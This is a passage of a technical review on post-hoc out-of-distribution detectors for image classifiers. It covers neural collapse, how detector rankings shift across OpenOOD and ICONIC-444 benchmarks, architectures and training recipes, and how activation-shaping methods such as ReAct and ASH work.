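# How architecture, pretraining and training recipe determine which feature-space out-of-distribution detector works

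## What feature-space detectors measure and what neural collapse is

An image classifier with ten classes gives every picture one of its ten labels, even when the picture belongs to none of those classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means spotting such inputs, so that a system can decline to answer or hand the case to a person. Inputs from the classes and conditions of the training data are in-distribution (ID). In most benchmarks, OOD inputs come from classes missing from the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of nearly 40 detection methods, counts even a blurred photograph of a dog as ID if the classifier has a dog class.

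Post-hoc detectors compute a score from an already trained network without changing its weights. They are often the only option, because the strongest networks owe much to pretraining on very large, sometimes private datasets, and Müller and Hein (2025) note in *Mahalanobis++* that changing such training is usually not feasible. Feature-space detectors are post-hoc detectors that use the network's internal activations, not only its output probabilities.

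Feature-space detectors can be excellent, but their performance varies widely between networks. Müller and Hein applied one distance-based score to two image transformers and tested both on NINCO, a hand-curated set of OOD images. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, the detector also accepted 31.3% of the OOD images on one network and 58.2% on the other, even though the second network was the more accurate classifier.

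### From features to a decision

Nearly all the scores below treat the classifier as two stages. An encoder turns an input x into a vector h of D numbers, called the penultimate features. A final linear layer turns h into C logits, one per class, using z = Wh + b, where W has one row of weights w_c for each class and b has one bias for each class. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

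A detector adds a scoring function S(x) and a threshold λ. Zhang and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of unfamiliarity and flag an input when S(x) ≥ λ. Müller and Hein use a negative distance as the score and reject an input when S(x) ≤ λ. The sign alone does not change the decisions.

Most comparisons use two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) interprets it as the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Random scoring gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

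Researchers disagree about which class to call positive. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, but it changes FPR95 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Müller and Hein treat ID as positive, which gives the definition of FPR95 above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, which makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

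FPR95 can vary widely depending on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. For example, if ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, AUROC is 81% either way, but FPR95 is 43% with ID as positive and 90% with OOD as positive. Comparing FPR95 values between papers therefore requires checking which convention each uses.

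*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranks detectors by a different pair of measures, AURC and AUGRC. Both add up the risk of accepting a misclassified or unfamiliar input across every fraction of inputs the system might accept, and lower values are again better.

Benchmarks also divide OOD inputs into near-OOD, which resemble the training classes, and far-OOD, which do not, but the line between them is partly a convention. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues draw it by content, counting other photographs of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand varied classes make that judgement hard, so for ImageNet they call a dataset near-OOD if existing detectors do badly on it. This is a little circular, because a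 gain on ImageNet near-OOD data is then a gain on data that earlier detectors handled badly, which a person might not call similar to the training classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measure distances between datasets with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and use them to sort the datasets into near, mid and far. By this measure, house-number photographs from the SVHN dataset are mid for networks trained on CIFAR and far for networks trained on TinyImageNet.

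### The basic scores

In the table, μ_c is the mean training feature of class c, and Σ_W is the covariance of training features around their own class means.

| Score | Formula | Points to OOD when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_c exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k) | low |
| Maximum logit | max_c z_c | low |
| Energy | −T log Σ_c exp(z_c / T) | high |
| Mahalanobis score (squared) | min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | high |
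| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖, where u = h / ‖h‖ and u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training feature, also scaled to length one | high |
| Residual | ‖(I − PPᵀ)(h − o)‖ | high |
| Feature norm | ‖h‖ | usually low |

Maximum softmax probability is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, and one of their results explains both why people distrust it and why it works. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, far too high for inputs that contain no digit. Genuine digits tended to get even higher confidence, however, and the AUROC was 90%, because detection depends only on how the scores rank the inputs.

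Softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding five to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the maximum logit by five and lowers the energy by five (T is a temperature, often 1). The maximum logit and the energy therefore keep information about the logits' overall magnitude, which can help or hurt detection. Apart from the bias, doubling h doubles every logit, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that this can make an OOD input with an unusually long feature vector look confidently in-distribution. Activation shaping changes only the input to these formulas, by clipping, pruning or rescaling h before the score is computed.

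The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by the spread of training features in each direction, so a deviation counts more in directions where ID features vary little. It models every class as a Gaussian with the same covariance, an assumption that many networks violate. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't require this assumption, only stored training features. Practitioners commonly scale the features to unit length first, which makes the distance depend only on angle, because two unit vectors separated by an angle θ have squared distance 2 − 2cos θ.

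Residual scores rely on the fact that any feature vector splits into a part that W acts on and a part that W multiplies to zero. The second part cannot change any logit, but Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) stress in *NECO*, a paper about a related subspace score, that it can still help distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes its residual from the training features rather than directly from the null space of W. It first shifts the origin to o = −W⁺b, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, so that the bias drops out of the logits. The columns of P are then the directions in which the shifted training features are largest, found by eigendecomposition, and the residual is the part of a feature outside their span. ViM multiplies the residual by a constant α, appends the result to the real logits as a "virtual logit" and recomputes the softmax. The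 probability of this extra class is the OOD score. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives α as the sum of each training example's largest logit divided by the sum of the residuals, which puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones.

Feature norm is the simplest score in the table, but also the one for which it is least clear whether OOD inputs score higher or lower. Earlier work found that OOD inputs tend to have smaller feature norms. Müller and Hein argue that this finding came mostly from simple networks with very long training and does not hold in general.

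### Neural collapse

What these formulas return depends on where training has put the features. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described one arrangement towards which training tends. They trained 480 networks of three convolutional types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, and kept going long after the training error had reached practically zero. Four things happened together, and the authors named the process neural collapse:

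- NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex: after subtraction of the overall mean, the class means become equally long and spread as far apart as possible, so that the cosine between any two of them is −1/(C − 1). Three classes make a flat three-pointed star and four make a tetrahedron.
- NC3, self-duality: the classifier's weight vectors line up with the centred class means, up to a common scale.
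- NC4, nearest class centre: the network's prediction comes to agree with a rule that picks the closest class mean.

NC3 and NC4 depend partly on NC1 and NC2. Papyan and colleagues proved that once features have fully collapsed onto a simplex, the linear layer that minimizes squared error has weights proportional to the class means and assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. They proved the same for the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent on cross-entropy loss converges to when the features are fixed and separable. Poor alignment between weights and class means therefore suggests that the network is some way from full collapse.

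To measure NC1 they compare two covariance matrices. Σ_W is the within-class covariance from the table above. Σ_B is the between-class covariance, the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over classes, with μ_G the mean of all features. The metric is

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C.

It is a ratio of the spread within classes (noise) to the spread between them (signal). The pseudoinverse is necessary because the C centred class means span at most C − 1 dimensions, usually far fewer than the feature space has.

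Published values are not always on this scale. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier divide by the number of classes, C, a second time. For VGG-13, a convolutional network, they report 0.0081 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0079 on CIFAR-100, which look like nearly equal collapse. Multiplying these values by 10 and 100, the respective numbers of classes, gives 0.081 and 0.79 on the scale of Papyan and colleagues, a roughly tenfold difference. The pseudoinverse also needs a numerical cutoff, which they set differently for their small networks and their ImageNet models.

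Self-duality compares the weight matrix with the matrix M whose columns are the centred class means. Each is first scaled to unit size, in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries):

self-duality = ‖Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖² = 2 − 2 Tr(WM) / (‖W‖ ‖M‖).

Despite its name, the number measures the mismatch between weights and means. It is 0 when the two are proportional and 2 when they are unrelated. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found averages of 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 networks trained from scratch, and of 0.85 to 1.27 for Vision Transformers pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The cosine between weights and means is therefore above 0.93 for the first group and between about 0.37 and 0.57 for the second.

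Papyan and colleagues first showed neural collapse in networks trained on balanced classes without data augmentation, dropout or pretraining, which is not how most people now produce a strong network. They also measured every property except NC4 on training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, confirmed the effect on training data but showed that it failed on test data for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A detector has to accept ID inputs that were not in the training set, and tight clustering of training features gives only limited assurance that it will.

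A larger gap is that the four properties constrain only ID features and don't determine where OOD features lie. Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed a fifth property, that the mean feature of an OOD dataset becomes orthogonal to the ID class means as training proceeds. They observed this in a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, both with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The property describes only the dataset's mean, and the features of a single OOD input can lie far from it.

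### Three classes in three dimensions

A classifier small enough to check by hand illustrates the differences. Its feature space has three dimensions, and its class means are (1, 0, 0), (−1/2, √3/2, 0) and (−1/2, −√3/2, 0). The means have length one and sit 120 degrees apart in a plane, which is the NC2 arrangement. Each weight vector is four times the corresponding mean, and there is no bias. Self-duality is therefore 0, and the classifier always predicts the class with the nearest mean. Features scatter around their class mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction.

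Two OOD inputs arrive. Input A has the feature vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), and input B has (0.2, 0.1, 0).

| Score | Typical ID input, class 1 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Maximum logit | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Energy, T = 1 | −4.0 | −3.6 | −1.3 |
| Feature norm | 1.0 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Residual | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | about 3 | 66 | 65 |

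Scores that depend only on logits cannot distinguish A from a slightly imperfect member of class 1. All three weight vectors have a zero in the third coordinate, so A's value of 0.8 there does not affect any logit, and the confidence would still be 0.99 if that value were 80. A rule that flags features with a small norm would also miss A, which is longer than a typical ID feature. The residual can detect A because it equals the third coordinate, and 0.8 is ten times the average ID residual.

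B is the opposite case. It lies in the plane of the class means, so its residual is zero, but it sits near the origin, where it doesn't strongly match any class. Its softmax confidence drops to 0.61, and its norm is less than a quarter of the usual. Scaling features to length one would discard the norm. An angle-based nearest-neighbour score would still detect B, which points 27 degrees away from the first class mean, but an input at (0.2, 0, 0) would land exactly on that mean after scaling and score as in-distribution.

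Combining scores does not necessarily combine their strengths. In this network the ViM constant α is about 50, so A gets a virtual logit of 40 and an OOD probability of almost 1. B gets a virtual logit of 0 and an OOD probability of 0.22, which is lower than the 0.5 for an ID input with an average residual. This toy example exaggerates the problem because it has only one spare dimension. In a real network, an input with no residual at all would be rare.

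The Mahalanobis score catches both inputs by nearly the same margin, but that margin comes from the tightness of the classes. Raising the within-class standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5, with the means, weights and both inputs fixed, raises NC1 from 0.013 to 0.33. The squared distances fall to 2.64 for A and 2.60 for B, while the typical value for ID inputs stays at about 3, and roughly four in ten ID inputs now lie farther out than either A or B. A's residual also separates it less clearly from ID inputs, about one in nine of which now has a larger residual. The logits of A and B stay the same, but those of the ID inputs change, and about 8% of ID inputs now fall nearer to the wrong class mean.

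NC1 has reflected the problem so far, but it would miss extra spread outside the plane of the class means. If the standard deviation stays at 0.1 within that plane and rises to 0.5 only in the third direction, NC1 stays at 0.013, because Σ_B has no extent in that direction and its pseudoinverse multiplies the extra spread by zero. Yet A's squared Mahalanobis distance drops from 66 to 4.56, which about a fifth of ID inputs exceed, while B's stays at 65. A low NC1 shows that the classes are tight in the directions that separate them, but the residual depends on the other directions, which NC1 does not measure.

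Real OOD inputs can resemble A, B or a mixture of the two, depending on the network. If unfamiliar images produce short features, energy or feature norm may be enough to detect them. If their features leave the plane of the class means, the residual can help detect them. The Mahalanobis score requires ID features to be compact in the direction in which the OOD features depart. Architecture, pretraining and training recipe determine which case applies, and the practical question is whether anyone can identify the case for a given checkpoint before the OOD inputs arrive.

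## How detector rankings change between benchmarks and architectures

On OpenOOD, which *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) describes as the largest OOD detection benchmark, the top-ranked detector depends on the dataset. Among post-hoc detectors tested on near-OOD inputs, nearest-neighbour distance ranks first for CIFAR-10, a temperature-scaled softmax score for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and the activation-shaping method ASH for the full ImageNet.

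### How OpenOOD is built

The first version of OpenOOD, released in 2022, mostly used small images such as CIFAR and handwritten digits, with one training run per method. Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in 2023 and published it in a journal in October 2024. It adds the 200-class ImageNet benchmark, includes two transformers in the full ImageNet experiments and repeats the smaller experiments three times.

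CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each use the other, plus Tiny ImageNet, as near-OOD data. For far-OOD data, both use digits from MNIST and SVHN, textures, and scenes from Places365. For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. ImageNet-200 keeps 200 of ImageNet-1K's thousand classes and uses the same OOD sets. The near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs are each unweighted averages over their datasets, so NINCO's 5,879 images count as much as SSB-hard's 49,000.

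For the three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent. For ImageNet-1K, they used already trained networks from the torchvision model library: ResNet-50, the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16, and Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within local windows. They tuned the detectors' settings on validation images separate from the test images.

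### Reversals with and without a new network

The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, in percent, for some of the post-hoc detectors. ASH sets the smallest activations in a feature vector to zero and rescales the rest, while ReAct clips the largest ones. Relative Mahalanobis takes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the training features of all classes. GradNorm measures the size of the gradient of the divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution.

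| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
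| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 / 57.55 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 72.96 / 90.25 |

The ranking of ASH and nearest-neighbour distance reverses between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance beats ASH by about 15 points, and ASH does worse than plain softmax probability. On ImageNet-1K, ASH beats nearest-neighbour distance by 7 points on near-OOD data and 6 on far-OOD data. GradNorm's score changes even more, from little better than chance on CIFAR-10 to 90% on ImageNet-1K's far-OOD data, five points above the softmax baseline.

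The larger network is unlikely to be the reason for this, as the middle column shows. ASH gains 17.3 far-OOD points between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, and 15.4 of them appear between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, where the network is still a ResNet-18. On ImageNet-200, ASH is already slightly ahead of nearest neighbours in both groups. The two ResNet-18s differ slightly because the CIFAR version takes 32-pixel images. The batch size also doubles from 128 to 256, but the other training settings match. The main changes are in the data: ten classes become 200, the images become larger and more varied, and most of the OOD sets are different.

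The Mahalanobis score drops at every step and ends barely above chance on ImageNet-1K's near-OOD data. Relative Mahalanobis reaches 76.99% there with the same ResNet-50 features, so the features contain information about these inputs that the plain Mahalanobis distance does not use.

Averaging the near and far columns would hide some of these differences. On ImageNet-1K, nearest-neighbour distance and softmax probability both average 80.6%, but nearest-neighbour distance is five points worse on near-OOD data and five points better on far-OOD data. The better choice depends on which kind of OOD input a system will receive.

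Random variation between training runs is too small to explain the large reversals. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation for ASH was 1.04 points on near-OOD data and 2.58 on far-OOD data, while for nearest neighbours it was at most 0.2. The ImageNet-1K results have no error estimate because each downloaded network is a single checkpoint, so ASH's near-OOD lead of 0.8 points over ReAct there might disappear in a second training run.

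Methods that change training are no more consistent across benchmarks. LogitNorm, which normalizes the length of the logit vector during training, reached near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs of 92.33% and 96.74% on CIFAR-10, better than any post-hoc score. On ImageNet-1K, its near-OOD AUROC was 74.62%, below that of plain softmax probability on a network trained in the standard way.

### From ResNet-50 to transformers

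Zhang and colleagues also kept the ImageNet-1K data fixed and replaced ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. They expected the transformers to detect OOD inputs better, because more accurate classifiers often do, and ViT-B/16 (81.14%) and Swin-T (81.59%) are more accurate than ResNet-50 (76.18%). They found no noticeable improvement. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on ResNet-50, performed significantly worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis worked much better on the transformers than on ResNets.

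They suspect that most post-hoc methods were designed for convolutional networks, so the methods tested may not have included a better detector for transformers. This is plausible because a method that clips or prunes activations relies on an assumption about what normal activations look like, and its designers would have checked that assumption on the networks they had. But the experiment does not test this directly, and the networks differed in more than architecture.

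Torchvision offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, v1 and the newer v2, which was trained for longer and with more augmentation and regularization. Xiong and colleagues found that v2 is 4 points more accurate than v1, but its OOD AUROC, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD data, is 12 points lower. They class torchvision's ViT-B/16 and Swin-T as v2 models. OpenOOD's ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.18%, which matches v1. OpenOOD's comparison of ResNet-50 with transformers therefore also compares an older training recipe with a newer one.

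The newer recipe affects some detectors more than others, so it could change their ranking even if the architecture stayed the same. When Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on ImageNet-200 with parts of the v2 recipe, the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance changed by a point or less. Label smoothing and mixup, which soften the training labels, lowered the AUROC of the maximum logit much more. ASH also computes its final score from logits, so some of its decline on transformers may come from the recipe, but OpenOOD's experiment cannot show how much.

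### A benchmark from a sorting machine

Nearly all the detectors above were developed on CIFAR and ImageNet, so results from a different kind of image are a useful check. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) introduces a dataset of 3.1 million photographs of objects falling through an industrial sorting machine against a constant blue background. The dataset has 444 classes, mostly foods, and its four classification tasks range from 7 kinds of almond product to 324 undamaged foods. Near-OOD inputs are other foods, and far-OOD inputs are non-food objects such as glass and stones.

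One study tested 22 post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-18 and a Compact Transformer (CCT), a small image-classification transformer, both trained from scratch. Averaged over the two networks, four tasks and three training runs, ViM scored 85.5% on near-OOD data and 93.6% on far-OOD data, and nearest neighbours scored 84.3% and 92.5%. The better of two ASH variants scored 78.9% and 85.7%, about the same as softmax probability. ASH lost the advantage it had on ImageNet, even though one of the two networks was a ResNet.

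Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to the images. They argue that controlled photographs of single objects produce compact feature clusters that distance-based scores can model well. They measured the ratio of between-class to within-class distance as about 3.67 for the 324-class food task and 1.31 for ImageNet. Their explanation fits the earlier account of why the Mahalanobis score needs tight classes. However, they took the food features from a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, so this measurement doesn't isolate the effect of the images either.

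Within the dataset, the advantage of the distance-based scores shrinks as the number of classes grows. On the 324-class task, activation shaping begins to beat nearest neighbours, ViM and Mahalanobis. The camera, background and networks stay the same, so the number of classes is a more convincing explanation here than on OpenOOD. But between the smallest and largest tasks, the training set also grows from 9,400 images to 291,600, and the near-OOD group shrinks from 380 classes to 63.

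The performance of Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours varied substantially between the two architectures and was generally better on ResNet-18, while ASH and the logit scores changed little. This is nearly the opposite of OpenOOD's result, in which ASH deteriorated on transformers and relative Mahalanobis worked much better on them than on ResNets. A detector's apparent robustness to architecture, like its average score, therefore depends on the networks and data used to test it.

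For the almond task, Krumpl and colleagues added larger networks and trained one of them, the small convolutional network ConvNeXt-P, both from scratch and from ImageNet weights. The table shows near-OOD AUROC, averaged over three runs. SCALE is related to ASH but rescales features without pruning them.

| Network | ViM | Nearest neighbours | SCALE | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-P, from scratch | 62.2 | 83.8 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
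| ConvNeXt-P, pretrained | 93.2 | 90.6 | 82.5 | 87.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained | 94.7 | 92.3 | 80.8 | 87.2 |
| ViT-S/16, pretrained | 84.7 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 86.8 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 78.9 |

ViM goes from the worst of these four scores to the best on the same architecture and task. The 31 points it gains with pretraining are several times the gap between the pretrained ConvNeXts and Vision Transformers. The second row shows that ViM can work on a convolutional network, so the difference between the first and fourth rows should not be read as a difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Pretraining is probably the main cause, but the length of training may also have differed. The run from scratch lasted 100 epochs, while the other pretrained networks were fine-tuned for 50.

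On this task, SCALE also does not follow the pattern that OpenOOD's results for ASH suggest, in which activation shaping works well on convolutional networks and badly on transformers. SCALE beats softmax probability by 7 points on ViT-B/16 and loses to it on every ConvNeXt. Its standard deviation reaches 7.4 points on the pretrained ConvNeXt-P, so that result is weak evidence, but its deficit on ConvNeXt-T is about three times the standard deviation.

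### How to check a published comparison

A reversal between two results identifies a cause only if little else changed between them. Architecture, dataset, number of classes, pretraining and training recipe tend to change together, because people usually download a network that already combines particular choices of each. Listing what stayed the same and what changed often settles how much a comparison can support. The comparisons discussed so far look like this:

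| Comparison | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD, CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K | Detectors | ID data, number of classes, most OOD sets, architecture, recipe |
| OpenOOD, CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18, most of the recipe | ID data, image size, number of classes, most OOD sets |
| OpenOOD, ImageNet-200 to ImageNet-1K | OOD sets | Number of classes, size of ResNet, recipe |
| OpenOOD, ResNet-50 to transformers | ID data, OOD sets | Architecture, recipe |
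| ICONIC-444, ResNet-18 to CCT | ID data, OOD sets, no pretraining | Architecture, optimizer, length of training |
| ICONIC-444, ConvNeXt-P from scratch to pretrained | Architecture, ID data, OOD sets | Pretraining, possibly length of training |
| Torchvision, ResNet-50 v1 to v2 | Architecture, ID data, OOD sets | Recipe |

None of the seven comparisons changes architecture alone. The last two come closest to isolating a single factor, and both show large effects with the architecture fixed. A claim such as "ReAct fails on transformers" should therefore include the checkpoints on which it failed, although architecture may still matter.

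The name of an architecture is not enough to fill in such a list. "ResNet-50" could mean either set of torchvision weights, and a paper may not specify which it used. ID accuracy often indicates the version, with about 76% on ImageNet-1K pointing to v1 and about 80% to v2. Model names in the timm library usually include the pretraining data. Krumpl and colleagues list their ConvNeXt-T as convnext_tiny.in12k_ft_in1k, which means it was pretrained on a 12,000-class version of ImageNet and fine-tuned on the 1,000-class version. Their Vision Transformers started from ImageNet-21K, so even the pretrained rows of the almond table differ in pretraining data as well as architecture.

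The pretraining data may also overlap with the OOD test data. Krumpl and colleagues include ImageNet photographs in a separate group of extreme-OOD inputs. A network pretrained on ImageNet may have already seen those photographs, so its results on that group are hard to compare with those of a network trained from scratch. The near-OOD results in the table don't have this problem because all those images come from the sorting machine.

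Comparing a detector with softmax probability on each network also shows how much of its change between networks is specific to that detector. ViM's near-OOD AUROC is 31 points higher on the pretrained ConvNeXt-P than on the one trained from scratch, but softmax probability also improves by almost 15 points. About half of ViM's gain therefore accompanies a general improvement in the network, and the rest is specific to ViM. The training recipe can also change the gap between detectors. On OpenOOD's ResNet-50, training with the augmentation method AugMix raises near-OOD AUROC by 4.0 points for ASH and 1.5 points for softmax probability, so ASH's apparent advantage depends partly on which ResNet-50 the benchmark uses.

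Isolating the effect of architecture would require training several architectures on the same data, each with several recipes and random seeds, and checking whether the ranking of detectors changes with the architecture or with the recipe. Using one recipe throughout is not always practical, because a recipe that suits one network could handicap another. Krumpl and colleagues, for example, trained ResNet-18 with stochastic gradient descent and CCT with AdamW, an optimizer common for transformers. Repeating the comparison under more than one recipe would at least show whether a reversal in the ranking persists when the recipe changes.

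## When activation shaping works and why it fails on transformers

ASH did much worse on OpenOOD's transformers than on its ResNet-50, partly because it uses percentiles and sums that work as intended only when no feature is negative. ResNet-50's features are never negative, but those of Vision Transformers and many newer convolutional networks can be. ReAct, which only clips large values, improves on the plain energy score on several networks where ASH scores OOD inputs as more in-distribution than ID ones.

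### The four methods step by step

Each method edits either the penultimate features h or the final weights W, recomputes the logits, and usually uses their energy as the OOD score. An activation here means one entry of h.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, clip large activations:

1. Collect the activations of ID images and take a high percentile of them, usually the 90th, as a cap c.
2. For each test input, replace every activation h_j with min(h_j, c).
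3. Compute the logits and the energy from the clipped features.

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, remove small activations instead. Their method, ASH, needs no training data because it sets a new threshold for every input:

1. Find the p-th percentile of the input's own activations, and record their sum S1.
2. Set everything below that percentile to zero, and record the remaining sum S2.
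3. Adjust the survivors. ASH-P leaves them alone, ASH-B sets each of the n survivors to S1/n, and ASH-S multiplies them by exp(S1/S2).

When Djurisic and colleagues pruned 90% of activations on ResNet-50 with ASH-S, replacing the separate threshold for each input with a single threshold computed from the training data raised FPR95 from 22.8% to 54.7%.

*Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCALE, which computes the same factor exp(S1/S2) but applies it to all the activations and prunes none. Apart from the bias, this multiplies every logit by the same number, so the predicted class stays the same.

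Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, edit the weights:

1. For each unit j and class c, average the contribution w_cj h_j over ID training images.
2. Keep the k weights with the largest average contributions and set the others to zero.
3. Compute the logits and the energy with the reduced weight matrix.

The following results are for an ImageNet ResNet-50, averaged over four OOD datasets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures).

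| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, no shaping | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| ReAct | 31.43 | 92.95 |
| DICE | 34.75 | 90.77 |
| DICE and ReAct together | 27.25 | 93.40 |
| ASH-P, 60% pruned | 50.32 | 89.04 |
| ASH-B, 65% pruned | 22.73 | 95.06 |
| ASH-S, 90% pruned | 22.80 | 95.12 |

Xu and colleagues tested SCALE on OpenOOD's datasets instead. Its near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs were 81.36% and 96.53%, against 79.63% and 96.47% for ASH-S.

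The two papers disagree about pruning. In the table, pruning alone improves on plain energy, but Xu and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more, and they credit ASH's success to the scaling. The choice of OOD data may explain some of the disagreement. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports that on OpenOOD's ResNet-50, ASH-P raised AUROC by almost three points on Textures and slightly lowered it on SSB-hard. In both papers that tested ASH-S on this network, it did much better than ASH-P, so the scaling clearly matters there.

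### Batch normalization and large activations

ReAct works if OOD inputs produce larger activations than ID inputs. Sun and colleagues saw this in ResNet-50, where all units had nearly the same average activation on ImageNet images. On OOD images, the averages varied widely and a few were very large. Those large values can raise the logits and make an OOD input look ID.

Their mathematical model shows how clipping helps. Suppose an activation follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values set to zero. Clipping at c then lowers its average by

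σ φ((c − μ)/σ) − (c − μ) [1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)],

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the reduction is 0.04 when σ = 0.5 and 0.20 when σ = 1. Doubling the spread makes clipping remove nearly five times as much, so OOD logits fall further than ID logits if OOD activations are more variable. A skew towards large values increases the effect.

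The model takes the larger spread as given. Sun and colleagues offer batch normalization as one plausible explanation for it. During training, a batch normalization layer estimates the mean and variance of each unit's values. At test time it uses those stored estimates:

output = γ (z − mean_ID) / √(variance_ID + ε) + β,

where γ and β are learned and ε is a small constant. If an OOD input gives z a different mean or a larger variance, the stored values no longer centre and scale it properly, and the output can be unusually large.

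To test this, they kept the network's weights and replaced the stored statistics with ones estimated from a batch of OOD images. The activations of the OOD images then looked like those of ID images. The average AUROC over the four OOD datasets rose to 97.1%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct and 86.2% for plain energy.

This supports the explanation, but not decisively, because normalizing a batch by its own mean and variance brings its activations into the usual range almost by construction. The test also normalizes ID and OOD inputs differently, which could itself help separate them. The method is unusable in practice because it requires knowing which inputs are OOD.

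Networks with other kinds of normalization are a useful comparison. Group normalization computes its statistics from each input separately, and weight normalization rescales the weights without storing any activation statistics. If mismatched stored statistics were the whole explanation, ReAct should do little for either, but it helped both:

| Normalization | FPR95 without ReAct | FPR95 with ReAct |
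|---|---|---|
| Batch | 58.41 | 31.43 |
| Group | 66.28 | 51.58 |
| Weight | 50.34 | 26.80 |

The network with weight normalization also produced irregular activations on OOD data. Sun and colleagues conclude that training adapts all these networks to ID data, which causes abnormal activations on other data.

Batch normalization is not enough to produce large OOD activations either. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each input's activations by size and compared the averages for ID and OOD data. The largest OOD activations exceeded the largest ID ones on ResNet-50, but were smaller on OpenOOD's ResNet-18s, which also use batch normalization. ReAct also helped most on ResNet-50, where it gained 3.1 AUROC points over plain energy. It gained 0.6 on the ImageNet-200 ResNet-18 and lost 0.7 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

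### What percentiles and sums assume

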